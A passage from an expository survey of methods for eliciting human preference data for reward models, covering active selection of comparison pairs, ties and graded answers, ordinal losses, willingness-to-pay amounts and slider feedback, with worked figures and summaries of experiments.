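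Their simpler algorithm takes the half-width of the confidence interval for each gap, subtracts the size of the estimated gap, and asks about the pair with the largest result. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A method that narrows all the intervals evenly gives every pair as many answers as the close pair needs, so its cost is proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. Zhao and Jun's algorithm stops asking about a pair once its sign is clear, so its cost is proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.)

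The algorithm saves comparisons if the developer needs to know which option is preferred in every pair. But it uses many of those comparisons on the closest pairs, where a wrong call usually does the least harm, and it would never finish if a pair were exactly tied.

### Experiments with language models

*Reviving The Classics*, a 2025 study by Yunyi Shen, Hao Sun and Jean-François Ton, compared eight ways of choosing pairs. It used responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models labeled the pairs in place of human annotators.

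In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts and gave every method 20,000 candidate pairs. Each method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs for labelling, and the researchers then retrained a small reward network on all the labels so far. They computed the D-optimal design from the network's last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of features. Finding the best batch would mean checking an enormous number of combinations, so they approximated it by estimating how much each pair contributes to the determinant and taking the highest-ranked pairs.

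The researchers tested how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts, and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design, with or without taking earlier answers into account, did better than the other methods and varied less between runs. It worked best with small batches and frequent retraining. Comparing responses from different prompts improved most methods further and helped entropy sampling the most.

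These tests evaluate the order of the responses, so they don't show whether D-optimal design recovered the sizes of the gaps between them. The method also depends on informative features, since even a good design is of little use without them.

Zhao and Jun used recorded human choices from the same Anthropic data and trained only the final layer of a reward model. Averaged over 50 runs, their algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually caught up with the new algorithm. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses, the new algorithm did better on average than the alternatives, but some confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

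They also simulated a case where uncertainty sampling fails. Forty of 100 pairs had small gaps and differed along nearly the same direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40, which gave little information about the other directions. It therefore left the signs of many easy pairs uncertain and did much worse than the other methods.

Han and colleagues choose pairs to improve the final language model. Their criterion gives more weight to errors that would change the model's responses more. The criterion depends on the best model, which is unknown, so they use the model before training instead. This works if the two are similar. In one simulation, the remaining shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than with a design for ranking items. They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on 50% or 60% of the Anthropic pairs. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the results of training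 on their selection to the results of training on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

Their criterion leaves out p(1 − p), which the proofs absorb into a constant by assuming bounded scores. One of their simulations also used rewards close together. The method may therefore do less well when many candidate pairs are lopsided.

A selection rule that suits one training method may not suit another. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared selection rules on several benchmarks and found that one existing heuristic performed well only for DPO.

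Random selection sometimes works as well as active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges, and found little or no improvement in win rates, although each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training. With one judge, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under random selection and stayed level under active selection.

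Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which picks prompts with varied responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. If those predictions are right, people's answers to such pairs are nearly certain and provide little information. *Reviving The Classics* tested a similar rule, and D-optimal design outperformed it. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against better designs, but it shows that a developer should compare any selection rule with random choice before adopting it.

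The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Their algorithm chooses informative pairs using a reward model that represents its own uncertainty. It also updates both the reward model and the language model as answers arrive and adds a small positive amount to each training signal, so choosing better pairs may account for only part of the tenfold saving. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

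### Practical limits

Choosing questions based on earlier answers complicates the statistics, because many standard confidence bounds assume the questions were fixed in advance. The more elaborate of Zhao and Jun's two algorithms handles this by repeating all the questions from its main phase at the end and fitting the final model to the new answers. This gives a valid guarantee but nearly doubles the number of questions needed for that phase.

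Counting answers can also overstate how much effort a midpoint item saves, since people take longer to decide between close options. In the standard drift-diffusion model, where noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two barriers, an even pair takes three times as long to decide as a pair with a gap of 6. Measuring that gap directly takes 4.6 times as many answers as using one midpoint item, but only 2.5 times as much decision time. Comparing by decision time also makes one midpoint item a better choice than two. These figures leave out reading time, which may matter more when the responses are long.

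Comparing two distant items through intermediate ones works only if the differences between neighboring items add up to the full difference. If the sigmoid is the wrong curve, or if people notice some differences more easily than others, the sum can be precise but wrong. Suitable intermediate items also may not exist. A developer can write a response halfway between terse and long-winded, but there may be nothing halfway between the right dose of a medicine and a fatal one that people would judge on the same scale.

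## Asking for graded answers and allowing ties

A developer who can't find a response halfway between two others can ask annotators how much better the preferred one is. Meta did this for its Llama 3 language models, with four levels: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". But according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta used the levels only to filter the data, discarding answers at the bottom two and treating the top two as the same.

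### What extra levels add

Suppose, as in Thurstone's account, that each time a person looks at a pair, they form an impression of the difference equal to the gap plus a random error. With logistic errors, this is the ordinary sigmoid model. A forced choice shows only whether the impression was positive, while a graded answer also shows roughly how large it was.

In the ordered logit model, thresholds cut the range of impressions into levels, and the person reports the level that the impression falls in. With thresholds at −1 and 1, for example, the person says "about the same" whenever the impression lies between them. The probability of a level that runs from a to b is

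σ(b − g) − σ(a − g).

The information in one answer is a sum over the levels, where each level contributes the square of its probability's rate of change with the gap, divided by that probability. *D-optimal Designs with Ordered Categorical Data* (2015) derives the matrix version for ordered answers, and *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (2017) covers a broader class of models. Here is the calculation at a gap of 4 with thresholds at −1 and 1.

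| Answer | Probability | Change per unit of gap | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.953 | +0.045 | 0.002 |
| About the same | 0.041 | −0.039 | 0.036 |
| Second is better | 0.007 | −0.007 | 0.007 |

The total is 0.045, compared with 0.018 for a forced choice. Most of it comes from ties, which are six times as common as reversals and also become rarer as the gap grows.

For logistic errors, the sum simplifies to

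information = (1 − sum of the cubed level probabilities) / 3.

A forced choice on an even pair has two levels, each with probability 0.5. The cubes of these probabilities sum to 0.25, so the information is (1 − 0.25)/3, or 0.25. As the levels become finer, each probability shrinks, the sum of the cubes approaches 0 and the information approaches 1/3. This limit is the same at every gap, because infinitely fine levels would reveal the impression itself, which is equally noisy whether the gap is 0 or 10.

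| Gap | Forced choice | Tie option (±1) | Seven levels (±1, ±3, ±5) | Answers for a standard error of 0.25: forced choice | Answers for a standard error of 0.25: seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.293 | 64 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.199 | 0.293 | 152 | 55 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.290 | 906 | 55 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0066 | 0.199 | 6,490 | 80 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.045 | 48,000 | 354 |

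With seven levels, a gap of 4 is almost as easy to measure as a gap of 0, but gaps well beyond the highest threshold are still hard to measure. At a gap of 8, nearly everyone chooses the top level, and the answer is about as informative as a forced choice at a gap of 3, because 8 is 3 above the top threshold. Measuring wide gaps therefore requires a label that people use only for very strong preferences.

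*Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) reports that, in disease mapping, turning a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no diagnosis loses the most information when the disease is very rare or almost universal. The table shows a similar pattern for forced choices, which lose 25% of the available information at a gap of 0 and 95% at a gap of 4.

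Merging levels can never add information. *BackSplit* (2025), a paper on medical images, proves this for labels in general. The size of the loss depends on the gap. Merging the top two of the seven levels on each side hardly changes the information on an even pair, but lowers it from 0.290 to 0.199 at a gap of 4.

Careless answers also reduce the information less with a graded scale than with a forced choice. If 2% of answers are random, the information at a gap of 4 falls by 37% with a forced choice but by only 5% with seven levels, because the graded estimate doesn't depend on a handful of reversals.

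Grading helps much less for near-even pairs, because the impression being graded is mostly noise. At a gap of 0.1, finding the sign with 95% accuracy takes 1,080 binary answers or about 920 answers on a seven-level scale. Even an ideal slider with infinitely many levels would need 810.

### Why the thresholds have to be stable

These figures assume that the analyst knows the thresholds and that people apply the same ones to every pair. These assumptions matter a great deal for wide gaps.

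Suppose the analyst offers a tie option but has answers about only one pair, with a gap of 4, and must estimate the tie threshold from those same answers. A small share of ties could mean that the gap is wide, or that it is moderate and people rarely call anything a tie. Only the rare answers favoring the weaker option can separate these explanations. The effective information per answer is then 0.0186, barely more than the 0.0177 from a forced choice. A standard error of 0.25 requires 860 answers, compared with 354 if the threshold were already known.

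The analyst can estimate the threshold from other pairs, and a thousand answers to pairs known to be even would give a standard error of 0.04. But if people use a threshold of 1 on the even pairs and 2 on the lopsided one, the analyst will estimate the gap of 4 as about 3, and more answers won't correct the estimate.

### Two models of a tie

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed the three-level model above in 1967. The rationale, as described in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is that some judges can't perceive small differences, so they declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. The probability is σ(g − α) for the first option, σ(−g − α) for the second, and the remainder for a tie.

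Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. He wanted the ratio of wins to losses to stay at e^g, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The probabilities of the three answers are then in the proportions

e^(g/2) : e^(−g/2) : t,

for the first option, the second option and a tie, where t is a constant that sets how common ties are.

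The models can predict the same tie rate for even pairs but very different rates for lopsided ones. If both predict 46% ties on an even pair, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 4% at a gap of 4, while Davidson's predicts 19%. If an analyst discards the ties and fits an ordinary sigmoid to the rest, the estimated gap is still 4 under Davidson's model but rises to 5 under Rao and Kupper's.

The two models' disagreement about near-even pairs may matter more. In Rao and Kupper's model, the people with the faintest impressions declare a tie, so the remaining choices are more reliable. At a gap of 0.1, those choices are right 53.6% of the time instead of 52.5%, and finding the sign of the gap takes about 940 answers. In Davidson's model, the people who choose are no more reliable than in a forced choice, and the 46% who declare a tie reveal nothing about the sign. Finding it takes about 2,010 answers,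 nearly twice as many as with forced choices. Whether a tie option helps therefore depends on whether the people who use it would otherwise have guessed. An analyst could test this by offering the option to only half the annotators.

### Training with ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) show in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if people who see a tie must choose and do so by flipping a coin, the estimated reward gaps shrink toward zero. The shrinkage is at most log((1 + θ²) / (2θ)), where θ = e^α and α is the threshold for seeing a tie. At a threshold of 1, that limit is 0.43, so a gap of 4 is estimated as about 3.6. Small gaps shrink by about a fifth, which makes their signs harder to detect. This shrinkage doesn't occur if people follow a faint impression when forced to choose, because their choices then follow the ordinary sigmoid.

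The proposed correction solves for the true gap during training. With Pythia-160M, a very small language model, it raised accuracy on held-out choices from 53% to 60% at the best of three settings for θ. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, two AI judges preferred the corrected model's responses to ordinary DPO's in 56% and 54% of decisive comparisons.

A further experiment had no human tie labels, so two language models labeled ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553, a fourfold difference that suggests how much the threshold depends on the judge. With Llama's labels, a version of DPO that models ties beat ordinary DPO once ties made up more than a fifth of the training pairs. It did slightly worse with Qwen's labels, perhaps because Qwen labeled too many pairs as ties.

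Chen, Yang and colleagues built both classical models into DPO. They too constructed their ties. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used as ties the pairs whose scores from an earlier DPO model differed least.

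Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response labeled as the winner, made the results worse. When the same pairs were labeled as ties, the new versions of DPO performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, whereas training on an ordinary choice always pushes them apart. Without ties, DPO gave some nearly equal translations very different scores. On held-out tied pairs, the score differences had a standard deviation of 13.2 at the lowest regularization setting, and training with Rao and Kupper's model reduced this to 1.3. The share of these pairs correctly classified as ties rose from 33% to 72%, while accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

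In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both classical models to human votes from Chatbot Arena, which include ties. With a single tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, the errors on tie outcomes exceeded 10%. When the tie parameter could vary between pairs, with a contribution from each chatbot, the errors fell by two orders of magnitude. Extra parameters always improve the fit somewhat, but an improvement this large is evidence against one stable threshold, at least when votes are pooled across many users and prompts.

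An analyst can also treat a feature the judge doesn't mention as a kind of tie. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask a language model to name the features on which two texts differ, and count each omission as evidence that the texts are close on that feature. Their statistical model also estimates how readily the judge mentions each feature, since a judge that rarely mentions grammar reveals little by leaving it out.

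### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers have mostly used graded answers by adjusting the logistic loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) compares three such adjustments. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the score difference before computing the loss. The developers of HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded human preferences, multiplied the loss by a weight. A third method replaces the recorded choice with a probability, called a soft label.

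| Level | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Gap implied by the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 | 0.6 |

With a margin, the loss for a choice is −log σ(score difference − margin). This is the loss for a win in Rao and Kupper's model, but that model also assigns probability to ties, and the margin loss does not. At a margin of 3 and equal scores, each response has a "win" probability of 0.047, and the other 90% is unassigned. The margin also inflates large score differences. If the choices on a pair imply a difference of 4 under the ordinary loss, a margin of 3 on every answer raises the best-fitting difference to about 7. When all the answers agree, the best-fitting difference is still infinite.

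A weight of 3 makes one answer count as three identical ones. This gives strong preferences more influence but does not measure their size. If everyone calls a response significantly better, the estimated gap is infinite with or without the weight. If 90% call it significantly better and 10% call it slightly worse, the weighted odds are 27 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the gap rises from 2.2 to 3.3.

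Soft labels are the only one of the three methods that gives each grade a finite target. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted choice probability equals the label, so training on "significantly better" moves the score gap toward 2.9 and shrinks any gap larger than that. This keeps the gaps from growing without limit, but the developer chooses their target sizes in advance. Raters may give the top grade whether a correct answer is compared with a slightly muddled one or with gibberish, and the model then learns the same gap for both pairs.

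Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these methods rests on a model of how people assign the levels, and that developers have to set the numbers by hand.

### Learning the thresholds from data

One proposal is to fit the thresholds together with the reward model. Three levels of preference in each direction, plus a middle level for near-equal responses, require six thresholds. A symmetric version assumes that matching levels, such as "slightly better" and "slightly worse", lie equally far from zero, which leaves three thresholds to learn.

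The first of their two losses is minus the logarithm of the probability that the ordered logit model gives to the observed level. Suppose the thresholds are at ±1, ±3 and ±5 and the annotator says "slightly better", which covers impressions between 1 and 3. The loss is lowest at a score difference of 2, where it is 0.77. At a difference of 6 it is 3.2, so training reduces the difference. The ordinary logistic loss at 6 is only 0.0025, and training on it would slightly increase the difference. The ordered logit loss keeps falling as the difference grows only when the annotator chooses the top level.

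The second, called the all-threshold loss, treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question. For the same answer, the score difference should be above −5, −3, −1 and 1 and below 3 and 5, and the loss adds a logistic penalty for each condition. An error that crosses several thresholds therefore costs more than one that crosses a single threshold. (As printed, the formula gives "about equal" and the lowest positive level the same target range, which looks like an indexing slip.)

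Neither loss is enough by itself. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training example in the right level, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss, and repeated scaling brings it toward zero, so there is no finite best fit. Unanimous answers cause the same problem, since a model that fits every label perfectly leaves no errors from which to estimate the noise. The researchers therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds. In training runs, the outer thresholds kept growing without the penalty and settled with it, but their size then depended partly on the penalty's strength. The ratios between learned gaps may therefore be more trustworthy than their absolute size.

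They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the human labels in HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score. The symmetric version of the first loss had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Its lead was sometimes large (84.3% against 80.2% for margins) and sometimes negligible (80.7% against 80.5% for soft labels). Margins or weights had the best average in three of the other five combinations. Each result comes from one training run, so some of the narrower leads may be due to chance.

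These benchmarks test only the order of the responses. Predicting the level that annotators chose is a more relevant test. On validation data from HelpSteer3, the model predicted the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On 448 test examples from HelpSteer2, those figures were 30% and 73%. Being within one level is a loose standard on a seven-level scale, because a prediction of "slightly better" counts as correct whether annotators chose "about the same", "slightly better" or "better".

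Fitting thresholds after training the reward model worked much worse. The best model trained with margins, weights or soft labels came within one level on only 49% of the HelpSteer2 test examples. Learning the levels during training evidently changed the scores themselves.

The symmetric ordinal model also made smaller mistakes. On RewardBench, it misordered 282 pairs by an average of 0.5 points, while a reward model trained on plain choices misordered 433 by an average of 3.8. Part of the drop in average size may come from the penalty, which keeps all the scores small, including the correct ones.

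In a robustness test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level at random. When they moved every label, the average RewardBench score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The method tolerates this kind of noise well, but the result also suggests that RewardBench scores hardly depend on the exact levels, so the benchmark may be unable to detect most of what graded answers add. They call this noise systematic, but each label moved independently, so the test doesn't cover annotators who always exaggerate, which is probably a harder problem.

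### Finer labels and the amount of data

Liu, Pan and colleagues treat a graded answer as a number between 0 and 1 and do not model thresholds. They assume only that the expected value of this number for a pair equals the pair's choice probability.

Suppose the choice probability is 0.8. Forced-choice labels are 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, so their variance is 0.16. If annotators can also answer 0.5, they could give that answer 40% of the time and 1 the other 60%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With a further level at 0.75, the variance could be as low as 0.01. The extra levels make the labels less noisy without changing where the loss function has its minimum.

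Their main theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random signs attached to the training losses. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. They prove that unbiased graded labels never give a higher complexity than unbiased forced choices, and that the choice probabilities themselves would do at least as well as either. The theorem does not quantify how many comparisons the finer labels save.

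The experiments used labels simulated from a large reward model, so the assumption was true by construction. A reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B reached 76.7% on RewardBench with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. Training on the exact probabilities gave 81.9%. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the results for two and five levels differed by less than half a percentage point.

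A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. Replacing a quarter of the choices with ties changed RewardBench accuracy by less than 2 points but greatly improved the predicted probabilities. For a model based on Gemma 2 2B, the average loss measured against the true probabilities fell from 6.5 to 0.6. Always predicting 50% would have given a loss of 0.69, so the model trained without ties predicted probabilities less accurately than a constant guess, even though it ordered most pairs correctly. Training only on ties was no better than always predicting 50%.

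Liu, Pan and colleagues consider Rao and Kupper's model unnecessary for reward learning, because a reward model doesn't need to predict ties and the threshold is one more setting to tune. Their alternative is simpler, but it requires annotators' labels to match the choice probability on average for every pair. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75 and people use it for preferences that split 60% to 40%, the estimated reward gap will be too large. An ordered logit model can learn what people mean by the label if they use it consistently.

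### When people use the scale differently

Suppose one annotator says "much better" when their impression of the gap exceeds 3, and another only when it exceeds 5. If the true gap is 4, the first will use the label 73% of the time and the second 27%. An analyst who assumes a shared threshold of 4 will infer a gap of 5 from the first annotator's answers and 3 from the second's. Asking either annotator again doesn't correct the error. Assigning annotators to pairs at random spreads the errors across the dataset, but with one annotator per pair, the estimate for each pair is still wrong.

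A label such as "slightly better" can be vague. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that it means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a definite gap of 1.1, but annotators must then predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own preferences. Since the experiments used simulated labels, they don't show whether people can do this accurately.

Another remedy is to compare levels only within one annotator's answers. *ResponseRank* does this with "slight" and "clear" preferences, although the gain on RewardBench was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant. A developer can also fit separate thresholds for each annotator if each has given enough answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs in which people called one response much better, because participants often changed their minds about slight preferences.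 The remaining labels are more reliable, but this selection removes the small and moderate gaps that would help locate the thresholds.

Graded labels carry some information about preference strength. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3 pairs with at least three annotators. They set aside one annotator's answer and kept the cases where the others all preferred the same response. When the others' average strength was between 1 and 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 3, the remaining annotator agreed with them in 96.4% of 3,236 cases. When it was higher, the remaining annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases. The direction of a preference is therefore more reliable when its label is stronger, but because agreement has already reached 100%, it can't be used to tell whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large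 as the step from 1 to 2.

The amount of noise may also vary between prompts. Forced choices can't distinguish a difference of 2 with ordinary noise from a difference of 4 with twice the noise, but graded answers could. If people answer "much better" whenever the difference they perceive exceeds 3, they will do so 27% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. This works only if they keep the same threshold when the noise changes. If they raise it in proportion, to 6 in the second case, graded answers can't distinguish the two cases either.

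Khorasani and colleagues try to allow for this by estimating a noise scale for each prompt. Most prompts in HelpSteer3 have only one pair of responses, too few to estimate a separate scale, so they train a small network to predict it from the prompt's features. Their version of DPO subtracts a margin of 1, 2 or 3 for the stated strength and divides the result by the predicted scale. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a variant that also adjusts for response length won 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, as judged by a reward model. The learned scale won 58% of comparisons with a constant one. The network's predictions may also reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to train it, so this gain doesn't prove that the network measures annotators' noise.

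## Asking for amounts: sliders, ratings and willingness to pay

Graded answers rank preferences by strength, but they don't show how many slight improvements would make up for one large one. A developer needs to know this whenever a change makes some responses better and others worse. Asking annotators for a number, such as a price or a position on a slider, is one way to find out.

### Frequency and importance

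*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose each improvement nearly every time, so a developer who infers importance from choice frequencies would treat the two as equally valuable.

In the main example, a developer chooses between two models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a serious medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units. Model B writes slightly better responses to the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better overall by 99.6 units.

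Training involves similar trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the comparisons it ended higher than it started.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer would most prefer if its only data are choices between responses to the same prompt, no matter how many of these choices it has.

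The proof uses two models and two prompts. For example, the first model answers a medical question better, and the second writes a better poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model, while another cares more about the poem and prefers the second. They agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they give identical answers. An algorithm that receives identical data must pick the same model for both, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

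This is a worst-case result. If one model is better on every prompt, binary choices are enough to identify it. The theorem also covers only comparisons within a prompt. A developer could instead find the exchange rate between prompts with binary questions, such as whether people would rather have the medical correction or 50 spelling corrections. If they prefer the medical correction to 50 spelling corrections but not to 500, and the value of spelling corrections adds up, then the medical correction is worth between 50 and 500 of them.

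### What repeated choices can reveal

The theorem assumes that every recorded choice reflects the person's true preference. Real choices are noisy, and a defender of binary data could reply that the noise contains the missing information. If the sigmoid model holds, enough answers determine every gap, and the gaps show how much each prompt matters. With a gap of 5 for the spelling correction and 10 for the medical one, people would reject the first about once in 150 choices and the second about once in 22,000.

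Even if there are enough answers to measure such rare reversals, the reply assumes that choices are equally noisy for every pair. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that the noise depends on how hard the options are to compare. Comparisons are easiest when one option is better in some respect and worse in none, as when two responses differ only by a typo. Nearly everyone will then choose the corrected response, even if they hardly care about the typo.

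In one of their examples, phone plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, plan X costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and plan X′ costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. For someone who uses 11.4 gigabytes a month, X and X′ each save about $11 compared with Y. But X is obviously better than Y, whereas seeing that X′ is better takes some arithmetic. People should therefore choose X over Y more consistently than X′ over Y.

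Shubatt and Yang tested their theory on choices between goods, lotteries and delayed payments. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer on problems with the most difficult trade-offs than on those with the easiest. Differences between people and closeness to indifference didn't fully explain this.

The reply also assumes that everyone has the same preferences, or that the analyst has many answers from each person. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from a snack experiment. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Under the sigmoid model, adding the first two preference gaps predicts 88% for the last pair. Si shows that people who choose without noise could produce the observed figures if 58% rank KitKat first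 and fruit snacks last and the rest are split among three other fixed rankings. The percentages would then show how many people hold each preference, but not how strongly.

Differences between people can hide which response is better on average. If everyone prefers the first response by 0.34 in log-odds, they will pick it about 58.5% of the time. The first response will be picked equally often in a population where 80% of people prefer it by 1 and 20% prefer the second by 8, but there the second response is better by 0.8 on average. Halpern and colleagues describe this problem for any nonlinear link between utilities and choice probabilities. They also report a limit for any method that uses one comparison per person, when each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the best achievable average utility exceeds the method's by a factor of about half the largest possible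 gap in log-odds. If that gap is 20, the method may achieve only about a tenth of the best average utility.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists have long used this question to measure how much people value goods.

Dollar amounts also depend on how freely a person spends. For similar improvements, one annotator might state amounts from $1 to $10 and another from $10 to $100. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This assumes the annotators' pairs are equally important on average. If one annotator got most of the medical questions, the division would make those improvements look less valuable than they are.

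The reward model then learns to predict the amounts. Its loss for a pair is

(score of the better response − score of the worse response − stated amount)².

Unlike the logistic loss, this loss is lowest at a finite score difference even if every annotator prefers the same response. If several people state different amounts for a pair, the best fit is the average of those amounts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with accurate amounts for every pair, this method finds the most preferred model. They assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever the improvement.

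The squared loss also gives more weight to important improvements. When the two scores are equal, the logistic loss has the same size gradient for every pair, while the squared loss has a gradient proportional to the stated amount. In one pair from their dataset, a user asked about common data structures, and the worse response was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. The stated amount was 6.34. In another pair, both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately but one was more formal, and the stated amount was 0.13. The initial gradient for the first pair is 49 times as large. For the same reason, a mistyped amount can have an outsized effect.

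### The dataset and its results

Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, who labeled more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The annotators said that stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than making a choice. For some items they stated the value relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars, and the dataset combines both kinds of answers.

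The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Dividing an annotator's amounts by their standard deviation removes exaggeration if the annotator inflates every amount by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate only when a topic sounds serious. Each training pair had a single annotator, so the training data don't show whether different people would state similar amounts for the same pair. On a small separate set, the annotators' answers agreed about 67% of the time.

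On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained with ordinary DPO. But the test used the same kind of label as the training data, so some of the improvement could have come from learning how people choose amounts rather than what they prefer. More cautious predictions can also lower squared error. If a model's predictions vary as much as the amounts but are unrelated to them, predicting the average for every pair would halve the error without using any information about the responses.

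Whitfill and Slocum also compare the distribution of amounts with a logistic curve, and find that the amounts cluster more closely around zero and have thinner tails. They take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. The argument fails because the model restricts the noise in choices about a given pair but allows the gaps to have any distribution across pairs.

A smaller experiment tested overall preferences directly. Annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, and also gave a choice and an amount for each prompt. Training on the amounts favored a model that the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts led to a preferred model 44 times and the choices 16 times, with ties counting as successes for both.

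This is the best evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs, because the target wasn't another price. Still, annotators who had just stated prices may have added them up to reach their overall preference. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it looked promising, which may have inflated the result.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on simulated labels from a reward model. Training on score differences produced a 50% higher average reward than DPO. It also did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. They conclude that amounts would be worth collecting even if a developer could get only a tenth as many of them as binary choices. But the simulated amounts contained no noise, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of asking people for amounts.

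With the real amounts, the gains were smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Test | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
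| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts did better on substance and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both models ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance, and the results depended heavily on τ, the setting that keeps the trained model close to the original. At the lowest τ tested, training on amounts ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At the highest, both ranked 34% correctly, which is below chance. On TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval, which test knowledge and reasoning, the two models scored within half a point of each other.

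### Sliders

Robotics researchers have used sliders to measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two videos of a robot's movements and asked them to move a slider toward the one they preferred. In their model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward, plus a normally distributed error, until the slider reaches its end. The difference needed to reach the end varies from person to person, so the algorithm estimates it together with the reward function.

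Without noise, a choice rules out every reward function that favors the other option. A slider position that isn't at the end of the scale also rules out reward functions that rank the two options correctly but get the difference between their rewards wrong.

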